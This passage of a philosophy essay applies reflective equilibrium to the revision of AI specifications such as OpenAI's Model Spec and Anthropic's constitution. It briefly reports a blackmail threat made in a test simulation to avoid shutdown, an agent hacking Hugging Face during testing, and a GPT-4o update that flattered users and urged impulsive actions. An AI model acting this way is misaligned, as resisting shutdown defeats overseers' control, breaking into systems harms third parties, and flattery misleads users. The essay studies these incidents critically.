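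Sometimes they will find no such reason. Scanlon then accepts that two conflicting views can be equally justified, but he calls this pluralism, not relativism. The judgment that two views are equally well supported can be as objective as the judgment that one is better supported. A jury may find that the evidence favours neither side without thinking that the truth depends on the juror. Freivogel also takes the lack of unique results as a reason to be a pluralist about justification.

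Pluralism is easier to accept for whole theories than for a decision someone has to make. If Anna learns that she disagrees with Ben only because of a random choice that neither can defend, it would be strange for her to remain confident about the trapdoor. She could keep using her theory but treat its verdict on the trapdoor as doubtful. A realist would add that at most one of them is right about it. This doesn't refute pluralism, since a false belief can be justified, but Anna still can't tell from the method what to do at the lever.

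### Setting disputed judgments aside

Folke Tersman would deal with disagreement earlier, by changing what goes into the process. He relies on the conciliatory view, which, as Cosker-Rowland (2017) describes it, requires us to revise a judgment when we find that someone we should regard as our epistemic peer disagrees. An epistemic peer is, roughly, someone as well placed as we are to get the answer right.

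Tersman (2024), in *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, argues that how people respond to disagreement is crucial to assessing the method. As Brun and colleagues explain his proposal, a person who disagrees with her peers about a judgment can no longer treat it as a considered judgment, so she should not use it as a starting point. If everyone follows this rule, they will start from more similar judgments and be less likely to reach radically different equilibria.

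Tersman admits that this leaves people with fewer judgments, which makes it more likely that several sets of principles will fit them. Suppose two friends agree that a bystander may throw the switch and may not push the stranger, but they disagree about the trapdoor, so they set that case aside. The principle "never use someone's death as a means" fits the two remaining judgments, and so does "never kill with your own hands". If each friend adopts a different principle, they will disagree about the trapdoor again.

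It is also hard to decide who counts as a peer. If two people disagree about nearly everything in ethics, neither has much reason to think the other is equally reliable. Tersman answers that people share some moral principles, and that there are ways to recognise a peer even when disagreement is widespread. Philosophers who defend a steadfast view also object that a person may keep her judgment despite a peer's disagreement. Tersman thinks this view is plausible only in cases unlike that of someone trying to justify her moral views.

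The proposal works best among people who already respect one another's judgment. A planter who regarded abolitionists as his peers would have to stop relying on his belief that slavery is permissible, which would be an improvement. But if the abolitionists regarded him as a peer, they would also have to stop relying on their belief that it is wrong. They could refuse because he profits from slavery, and Rawls distrusts judgments made by people who stand to gain from them. The planter would find it harder to identify a comparable fault in the abolitionists, though he might well convince himself that he had found one.

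### Overlapping consensus

Even if several equilibria can be equally justified, people who live under the same laws need to agree on some things. Annette Baier objected that Rawls seemed content to find a theory that fitted his own judgments and to accept that other people might need a different one. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls looked for principles that people with different moral outlooks could share.

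He called these outlooks comprehensive doctrines. They include religions and general moral theories such as utilitarianism. Rawls thought that citizens of a free society would always disagree about them, but that they might still accept the same principles of justice for different reasons. For example, a Christian might support religious freedom because she thinks forced belief is worthless, while a utilitarian might support it because persecution causes misery. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. If each citizen has reached wide reflective equilibrium and they all affirm the same conception of justice, they are in what Rawls called full reflective equilibrium. (The formal models use "full" in a different sense.)

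Rawls did not try to show that such a consensus was likely. Richard Lohse, whose work Brun and colleagues summarise, investigated whether it was, using a version of the formal model in which people change one sentence at a time. His simulated citizens could consider four comprehensive doctrines, twelve judgments about particular matters and one political conception of justice. Each citizen began with random judgments about the particular matters and worked separately.

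Lohse varied how the four doctrines were related to the political conception. People ended up accepting the conception about a third of the time on average when none of the doctrines implied it, and about three-quarters of the time when all four did. This agrees with Rawls's expectation that most doctrines would have to support the conception. Lohse also found that people often accepted the conception when rejecting a doctrine committed them to it, but it is hard to think of a real moral doctrine and a conception of justice related this way.

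When all four doctrines were neutral, nobody accepted the political conception. This follows from the design of the simulation, because the conception was connected to the citizens' judgments only through the doctrines. A real citizen might accept religious freedom because it fits her judgments about particular acts of persecution, even if her general moral theory is neutral on it. For this reason, Lohse proposes adding political judgments to the model.

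Even if most individuals would accept the conception, a group may be unlikely to reach consensus on it. If ten citizens each had an independent 75 per cent chance of accepting it, all ten would do so only about 6 per cent of the time. In a real society, people who grow up under the same constitution may have similar judgments about it, which would make agreement more likely, but their shared upbringing would then explain some of that agreement.

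### Asking the public

Philosophers can also bring in other people's views before they reach an equilibrium. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane (2021) propose drawing on surveys of public opinion. Akira Inoue and colleagues used a survey to compare theories of distributive justice, including prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and a refined form of sufficientarianism, which is mainly concerned that everyone has enough.

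As Brun and colleagues explain, Inoue's team presented thought experiments to members of the public and used Akaike's method to balance a theory's fit with the answers against its simplicity. The team found that a refined form of sufficientarianism did not beat prioritarianism. Because the method penalises complexity, a researcher can discount answers that a theory could fit only by adding a special exception. But a theory that summarises many people's answers well may be one that none of them accepts, and its success doesn't show that their answers are right.

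Combining people's views can also create conflicts that no individual has. Suppose three people have each reached equilibrium on the following claims:

| | Torture is always wrong | Sleep deprivation is torture | Sleep deprivation is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

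The majority views in the survey conflict with each other, even though each person's answers are consistent. A researcher who relies on the survey has to give up one of those views, and the results don't determine which. If she chooses alone, the resulting equilibrium reflects her judgment as much as the public's.

Interviews let people give their reasons. For a study of disadvantage published in 2007, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provided services to them. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they report revising their theory in response to the interviewees' theories as well as the interviewees' intuitions. De-Shalit has since recommended finding participants by walking through different parts of a city and starting conversations. This could reach people who would never answer a survey, but it would miss those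 who are housebound or unwilling to talk to a stranger.

Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, argues for using the public's judgments about particular cases but not its theories. She thinks Wolff and de-Shalit expect too much of the public, since many people have no general moral principles, and those who do may hold principles that conflict. The public's judgments about cases have the advantage of being independent of the principles a philosopher wants to test, which may have shaped the philosopher's own judgments.

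In Baderin's proposal, the philosopher is still the one seeking equilibrium. She may reject the public's judgments, but if she always does so, she isn't seriously testing her theory against them. Surveys also let her present the cases to different people in different orders and see which verdicts change. She can't easily do this with her own judgments once she knows the cases. But randomising the order won't remove a prejudice that most participants share. In a slaveholding society, a survey limited to citizens would probably have supported slavery.

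Another problem is that the adjustment goes mainly in one direction. The philosopher can revise her principles to fit the public's judgments, but survey respondents never learn which principles their judgments support or conflict with. Respondents who condemned a policy might change their minds if they saw that their answer conflicted with a principle they accepted. To give them that chance, the philosopher would have to go back to them with the proposed principle, explain where it conflicts with their answer, and ask which of the two they would keep.

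## Revising an AI specification after a failure

Companies that develop AI models also write down principles, collect judgments about cases and revise one in light of the other. An AI specification is a written statement of how a model should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. Developers sometimes revise these documents much as a philosopher revises a principle after finding a counterexample. But a developer also has to train the model to follow the text, so a model can behave badly even when its principles are sound.

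### Locating the fault

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. Suppose a new model lectures the user anyway, and someone complains. In outline, the developer then has to go through these steps:

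1. Judge whether the answer was wrong.
2. Compare the answer with the text to locate the fault.
3. Change the text, the judgment or the training.
4. Check earlier cases again, in case the change has spoiled answers that used to be right.

The second step depends on how the text, the judgment and the model's behaviour line up:

| The text | People's judgment of the lecture | The model | What has to change |
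|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the lecture | Wrong | Lectures | The training |
| Permits the lecture | Wrong | Lectures | Either the judgment, or the text and then the training |
| Forbids the lecture | Right | Doesn't lecture | Either the judgment, or the text and then the training |
| Forbids the lecture | Right | Lectures | Either the text, or the judgment and then the training |

The last three rows show the familiar conflict between a principle and a judgment. The first row has no counterpart in reflective equilibrium, which compares only what a person accepts. For example, someone who believes in keeping promises but breaks one out of laziness hasn't found a counterexample to her principle.

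OpenAI treats it as a serious bug when training accidentally teaches a model to depart from the Spec, and responds by adjusting either the behaviour or the Spec. Adjusting the Spec makes sense if people judge the model's answer to be better than the one the Spec required. If they adjust it only because retraining is expensive, they are changing a principle to excuse a failure to follow it.

Models often depart from their specifications. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models can do, so some of the gap is deliberate. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons may behave differently in a new situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that compliance in OpenAI's own tests ranged from 72 to 89 per cent depending on the model. Anthropic similarly warns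 in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

The fourth step is harder for a developer than for a philosopher. A philosopher can revise her principle about promises without changing her views on trolley problems. But training a model not to lecture people about tobacco might also change what it tells someone who is thinking of taking up smoking, even if the specification's section on health advice stays the same.

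### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later.

The Spec already ruled this out. In February, the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал had reported in *ChatGPT станет другим* that, under a new version, models should offer honest feedback instead of unfounded praise and give the same factual answer however the user words the question.

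In its first account of the failure, quoted in the community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the training. It explained that it starts from the principles in the Spec and teaches models to apply them partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

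The clicks were judgments too, but many can hardly have been what Rawls calls considered judgments. A user who has just read that his business plan is brilliant has a stake in the answer and little wish to doubt it, so Rawls's filter would exclude his verdict. If OpenAI had asked him a month later, after the business had failed, he might have preferred the criticism.

The filter would have worked less well for OpenAI's own testers. Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers found the model "slightly off" and that OpenAI went ahead with the update. The testers were right, but a verdict that vague might well fail Rawls's confidence constraint.

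Flattery has been hard to get rid of. On 29 October 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT's free and cheaper Go plans, partly to reduce overly flattering language. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the announcement. The Spec had opposed flattery since at least February 2025, so changing the principle again would probably not have helped.

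### Brophy's comparison with wide reflective equilibrium

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that developers of large language models (LLMs) have arrived at something like wide reflective equilibrium without intending to. His main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles. An AI system then uses the same principles to choose between answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind chosen.

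Brophy matches each part of the philosophical method with a part of AI development, but some of the matches are much closer than others:

| Part of the method | Brophy's counterpart | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgments | The books and websites from which a model first learns | No single person or group holds all these opinions |
| Considered judgments | People's rankings of answers, and examples they have chosen or written | The conditions may not favour good judgment |
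| Principles | The constitution, and also the trained model's tendencies | The tendencies can conflict with the constitution |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and psychology, but also the constitution | The constitution can't give itself independent support |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of feedback and training | The model changes, but the principles may not |

The second match is the best because people who rank answers make judgments about cases, and a developer can remove careless or biased judgments much as Rawls wanted to. The third is more misleading because it counts both the written text and the model's behaviour as principles, which hides the possibility that the text is right and the model doesn't follow it.

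Brophy cites a simulation that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid a shutdown. Brophy compares such red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the search for counterexamples. But Anthropic's principles didn't permit blackmail, and nobody decided that they should, so the test gave Anthropic a reason to change the model rather than to doubt the principles.

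The fourth match conflicts with Daniels's independence constraint. Research on bias might give a developer separate grounds for preferring one principle to another, but a constitution can't support the principles it contains. Brophy partly concedes this by accepting that a constitution is a set of instructions from the developer, not a theory with evidence of its own. He also accepts that a model's "judgments" are outputs, not beliefs, and that the designers do the reflecting.

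His main complaint is that Constitutional AI relies on a fixed constitution, so verdicts about cases can't correct the principles. He would let persistent conflicts trigger a human-supervised review of the constitution. The complaint is fair for a single round of training but less so over time, since Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution with a new one in January 2026.

Brophy also wants developers to be able to revise the principles in response to a model's answers. But a developer should count an answer against a principle only after people have considered the answer and judged it better than what the principle requires. Otherwise, developers might drop a good rule merely because a model kept breaking it.

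### Judges and precedents

The law gives past cases a firmer role. In Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), a judge facing a new case starts with the written rules and looks at how earlier courts applied them. If several rulings would fit those precedents equally well, she chooses among them on grounds such as justice or policy. She gives her reasons, and later judges can use her ruling as a precedent.

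Caputo argues that aligning AI models with human values has the same structure. He compares Constitutional AI with Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of principles. He compares methods that rely on past cases with Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning as analogy.

OpenAI makes a similar comparison, pointing out that a written constitution can't anticipate every case, so a legal system also needs rulings to settle unclear ones. The Spec's sample answers, such as the one about the tobacco company, partly serve the same purpose by showing how a principle applies to a hard request.

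Precedent can require a judge to follow a decision she disagrees with, but no verdict has that authority in reflective equilibrium. OpenAI can rewrite its sample answers whenever it likes, since it acts as both legislature and court. OpenAI claims that publishing the rules constrains it, because it has to make any change explicit. This constraint is weaker than precedent, but it lets outsiders ask why an answer that was right in one version is wrong in the next.

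### How the Model Spec has changed

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several revisions. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. It also added a section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the model.

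In August 2026, OpenAI removed outdated guidance for models that predated its reasoning models. Some rules in a specification exist only to make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, OpenAI had advised earlier models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, which newer models learn to do in training. A rule like this can become unnecessary without ever having been wrong, though it would be odd to say the same of a moral principle.

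A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Some of the changes were:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What to call the model | "The assistant" | "GPT" |
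| Main sources of risk | Misaligned goals, execution errors, harmful instructions | Manipulation by third parties, failures originating with GPT, harmful instructions from users or developers |
| Authority of the principle on controlling side effects | Root level, which nobody can override in a conversation | User level, which the user can override |

The new version also has a root-level rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if a task looks like a simulation or a test. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revision came after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had, during testing, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

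The rule fits that incident well, but OpenAI didn't give the incident as a reason for the change in its release note. It's also unclear whether the old text was at fault. By then, the Spec had required agents to stay within an agreed scope for months, and breaking into another company's systems was presumably outside it. The new rule removes one possible misreading, that harm done in a test doesn't count, but it can't do much about an agent that doesn't follow the text.

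Mowshowitz asks why the rule covers only side effects and suggests that the agent should treat all effects as real. OpenAI could answer that the user has at least requested the direct effects. But an agent that mistakes a real website for a simulated one may also be wrong about its target, so Mowshowitz's suggestion seems better.

### A clause for every incident

Brophy borrows a warning from Lakatos's later work on science, which distinguishes research programmes that make new predictions from those that rely on repairs after the fact. A model that needed a new fix after every round of red teaming would be the second kind. The same worry applies to a specification that gains a clause after every scandal. The Spec grew from 10 pages to 63 within its first year, by February 2025, according to 24 Канал.

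A new clause isn't necessarily ad hoc. The clause about side effects has support beyond the Hugging Face incident, because an agent could mistake a real task for a test in many other settings.

OpenAI has also removed clauses. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October revision dropped most of the detailed guidance on style because OpenAI thinks a model should adapt its style to each user. Mowshowitz objects that some of the removed guidance, such as advice to love humanity, was not about style.

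Anthropic relies less on detailed rules. Yuval Shany describes Claude's constitution as mostly broad standards in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The constitution still contains some firm prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

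Broad standards need fewer repairs, partly because few answers clearly contradict them. Thomson's principle that one duty "outweighs" another had the same advantage, and the same drawback of being hard to test. If a model tells a nervous speaker that a mediocre speech was good, people can argue over whether it acted with care. OpenAI observes that "be honest" is a good value but doesn't settle every decision, and under the Spec the model should be polite but not tell white lies. The rule against white lies is easier to test and to find a counterexample to.

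Sample answers can make a broad value more precise, but only if they concern difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer. A case helps us choose between two principles only when they imply different answers.

### Whose judgments count

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Anthropic's constitution makes the company's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. In both cases, the people who decide whether an answer was wrong work for a company that may gain or lose money from the decision.

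The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* openly lists "protecting it from legal and reputational harm" among the company's goals. Brophy suspects that developers sometimes care more about avoiding scandals than about whether their principles are morally right. Like the hospital director who would lose her job if an inquiry found against her doctors, developers may still be right, but they have a reason to double-check any verdict that suits them.

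Commercial pressure can also affect which cases anyone considers. A rude answer that spreads on social media will probably get a quick review, but if a model gives slightly bad advice to a million people who never notice, no complaint arrives to start a revision.

OpenAI responds partly by committing in the Spec to train models for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. It also publishes the text so that outsiders can criticise it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people and changed the Spec in response to some disagreements. These precautions are useful, but the company still chooses which objections to accept.

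OpenAI adds that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. This is encouraging as a way of running a company, but it is weaker evidence that the principles are right, because the judgments of people who share an employer are not independent.

### Asking the model

Anthropic also consults its models. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among the constitution's contributors. Anthropic wants Claude to adjust moral principles and intuitions in light of each other, and hopes that Claude will endorse the constitution's values after reflecting on them. If it does, Claude and the constitution will be in something like reflective equilibrium.

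Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude, so Claude might have endorsed a worse one just as readily. Suppose a model would endorse a good constitution 99 per cent of the time after training on it, and a bad one 95 per cent of the time. If we start by thinking the constitution is equally likely to be good or bad, the model's endorsement raises the probability that it is good from 50 to only 51 per cent. An objection would lower that probability from 50 to 17 per cent.

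With figures like these, an objection is much more informative than agreement. Anthropic similarly doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right, since training shapes that endorsement, but it does want to know where Claude disagrees.

An objection might still come from faulty training or a leading question, so the developer would have to look for the fault just as it would after a bad answer. Anthropic might learn more by showing the constitution to a model it hadn't trained on the text. That model's agreement would be stronger evidence than Claude's, though both would have learned from many of the same books and websites.

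## Procedures that draw AI principles from many cases

A company that revises its specification after each failure learns from one case at a time, mostly cases that somebody complained about. Several research groups have instead used language models to find principles that fit hundreds or thousands of judgments at once. This is much faster, but hardly any of these procedures have someone check whether the judgments were right.

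### Two early attempts

*Case Repositories* (Feng et al., 2023) proposes supplementing written principles with precedents. Experts, members of the public and language models assemble a collection of cases that reflects a community's values, and developers use it to guide a model. Caputo, who has since begun working with the group, explains that people can often agree about a particular case when they would never agree on a principle or its meaning. He calls this convergence on specific reflective equilibria, which stretches the term, since people who agree only about cases have no principles to adjust. Someone also has to decide which precedent a new case resembles, which was Thomson's difficulty with the bystander at the switch.

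*IterAlign* (2024) derives principles from a model's bad answers. It repeatedly uses red teaming to find the model's weak spots, writes new principles to address them, and trains the model to give better answers. The paper reports that this made models up to 13.5 per cent better at avoiding harmful answers. This doesn't show that the principles themselves were good, because training on better answers might have helped regardless of the principles used. Writing principles in response to failures could also automate the habit of adding a clause for every incident.

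### Compressing choices into principles

Much of the data that developers use to train models consists of comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce those choices. This reverses Constitutional AI, which starts with the principles. The aim is to find the list of at most *n* principles with the highest agreement, meaning the percentage of comparisons in which a model following the list picks the same answer as the person did. The procedure has five steps:

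1. For each comparison, a language model proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and records which answer it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help, ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top *n*.

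The last step also removes any principle that applies to less than 10 per cent of the comparisons. With 65 comparisons, a principle that applies to 20 and is right on 14 scores 8 and may be kept, while one that applies to only five is removed even if it is right on all of them. This is a sensible guard against overfitting, but it would also remove a rule against helping people build bombs if only a few of the comparisons involved bombs.

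Findeis and colleagues first tried the procedure on 30 artificial comparisons that followed three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. It often recovered something close to the rules. They then used real people's choices, drawing principles from 65 comparisons and testing them on another 65. GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them, because its own preferences already matched most people's.

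To make the test harder, the researchers reversed every choice, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the better one. GPT-4o's judgments matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices without principles, and 66 per cent with principles drawn from other reversed choices. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. When the researchers used 324 comparisons for each stage, GPT-4o matched 34 per cent without principles and 61 per cent with them.

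The principles therefore generalised to comparisons not used to produce them, though they left about a third of the reversed choices unexplained. The experiment also shows that the procedure changes the principles to match the choices but never changes a choice. If people consistently preferred false and insulting answers, it would search for principles that favour falsehood and insults.

A developer can still use the results to reconsider the choices, but has to do so separately, after the procedure has finished. Earlier studies found that people who rate answers sometimes prefer an assertive answer to a true one. If the list includes "select the more assertive answer", a developer who finds that principle indefensible has a reason to distrust the choices behind it.

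### Adding people's reasons and values

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, note that a choice can have several explanations. In one of their examples, a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers politely ask what this means. The person comparing them preferred the longer answer, which suggests a principle in favour of detail, but she wrote that the shorter answer's tone was a little snarky because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

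Their procedure, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore starts from the reasons people gave for their choices in the HelpSteer2 dataset and from what people wrote in the PRISM survey when asked how AI should behave in general. A language model turns both into candidate principles, and after grouping similar ones, it summarises the most typical members of each group. The procedure scores principles drawn from reasons by how well they predict people's choices, and principles drawn from general statements by how similar the statements in their group are to each other. The constitution that Bell and colleagues tested contained the five best principles from each source.

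They wanted the second source because people who rate a model's answers rarely mention principles that the model already follows. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5 per cent of the HelpSteer2 explanations and 10.7 per cent of the PRISM statements, and words related to fairness appeared in 0.7 and 11.5 per cent. The same problem affects any developer who learns only from complaints. If a rule against threatening users works perfectly, nobody complains about threats, and the rule may start to look unnecessary.

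Bell and colleagues recruited 101 people to compare their grounded constitution with one made by Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 51 who saw both in full, 41 preferred the grounded constitution for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Forty-three rated it higher on moral grounding, and 2 rated it lower. The other 50 rated individual principles without seeing either full constitution. On average, they rated the grounded principles slightly lower on all nine questions, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

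Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. For example, each rule in a list about clear and direct writing may be acceptable, but only someone who reads the whole list will notice that no rule concerns honesty or harm. This supports the view that people should compare whole systems of principles, as wide reflective equilibrium requires. It also suggests that developers who revise one clause at a time may miss such gaps.

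The survey doesn't show that asking for reasons helped, because the grounded constitution also had five principles drawn from general values, while the other had none. All 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution, and those themes were much more common in the general statements than in the reasons. Testing a third constitution based on the reasons alone could have separated the two effects.

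They also trained a version of the small model Mistral-7B on each constitution. Both versions scored about 62 per cent on a test of general knowledge. On 100 prompts meant to provoke bad answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the answers from the version trained on the grounded constitution and 37 per cent of those from the other.

Grounded Constitutional AI uses judgments at several levels of generality, as Rawls did, but it has no step for revising them. The best principles from each source go into the constitution even if people's stated values conflict with their choices. The people who supplied the reasons and values never saw the resulting principles. Bell and colleagues regard the constitution as only a candidate, which developers should take back to the people it is supposed to represent.

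### OpenAI's public consultation

In 2025, OpenAI consulted the public to learn where people disagreed with its existing Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings, without reading the Spec. A reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker then applied the Spec to rank the same answers.

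On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so it might agree with people even where the Spec leaves the answer open.

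OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model suggested a change to the Spec, and OpenAI kept the suggestion if it brought the ranker's verdicts closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher caught some things that the automated version missed, including people's desire for a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

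The company's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, lists a clarification about political persuasion among the accepted changes and two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt:

| Subject | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified that the Spec allows it whatever the politician, party or topic | The old wording left room for interpretation |
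| Political messages tailored to particular people or groups | Kept the ban, although many participants favoured such messages | Risk of manipulation on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed it, although a large share of participants supported it | Safeguards needed more work |

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec contains the clarified wording and keeps the ban on tailored messages. One of its examples, in which the model agrees to write a paragraph calling conversion therapy outdated and harmful, is relevant to the disagreement about pseudoscience.

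The consultation comes closer to reflective equilibrium than the two procedures for extracting principles, because either the text or the judgments can be revised. OpenAI had an argument for keeping the ban on tailored messages. The participants had judged one answer at a time, and an answer that looks harmless on its own may be dangerous if a campaign can generate a million like it. But OpenAI overruled the participants without going back to them with its final proposals, so it never learned whether this argument would have changed their minds.

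OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt a change to a principle that ranks high in the Spec's order of authority. Caution is understandable when a principle protects against serious harm, but a high rank only determines which instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict, and is not evidence that the principle is correct.

### Criteria for a single prompt

Participants in the same study also described what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compiles these responses into about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Participants had rated the criteria from −10 to 10. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict with each other.

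In a follow-up, 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons. The full and short versions of the criteria matched these preferences about equally well, even though the full version averaged 15 criteria per prompt.

This measure shows how well the criteria predict people's preferences, and can easily miss the loss of a minority's view. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The short version omits both criteria, which avoids the conflict without requiring a principle for when religious context is relevant. The follow-up also used new answers to old prompts, so it does not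 show how a model should treat a prompt without its own criteria.

### Searching a specification for conflicts

A developer can also look for problems in its principles without asking the public. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving its systems to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also added versions in which the user clearly favours one value, bringing the total to over 410,000 scenarios.

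Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure, and counted 1.5 or more as high. Six scores of 3 and six of 6 give exactly 1.5. One outlying score can also be enough to reach the threshold, since eleven scores of 6 and a single 0 give about 1.7.

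In a varied set of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000. The researchers designed the scenarios to divide the models, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Different companies also give their models different principles to follow.

Five OpenAI models provided a better test, since OpenAI had trained them all to follow the same Spec. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with it, and the majority decided. An answer failed if it broke the Spec or if its compliance was unclear:

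| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five very different answers all fail to comply with the Spec, the Spec itself is probably at fault. For example, some requests ask for information that could help either a researcher or a criminal. Refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering breaks a safety rule. Five failures are good evidence of such a conflict, but not proof, because a sixth answer might have satisfied both principles. The result also depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In the scenarios where the five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7 per cent of the time when failure required a majority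 of judges, and 49.4 per cent of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

The judges often read the Spec differently. Any two judges agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the answers. One answer gave a parent a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. OpenAI has found in its own tests that a model judges compliance more accurately when given a note on what counts as compliance for that prompt, although in theory the Spec should be enough.

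Some of the apparent contradictions may disappear on reflection. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this conflicts with the Spec's example of the tobacco company. But a tobacco company's business plan need not contain falsehoods, whereas the essay would have to argue for a false conclusion. A developer who thinks this difference matters can keep the tobacco example and approve of the refusal.

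The stress test can show a developer where principles may conflict, but not which one should take priority. The judges compare answers with the Spec, and nobody says which answer would be best. In one scenario, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safe ways for the user to protect himself, while others only refused. All of the answers complied with the Spec, so it gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

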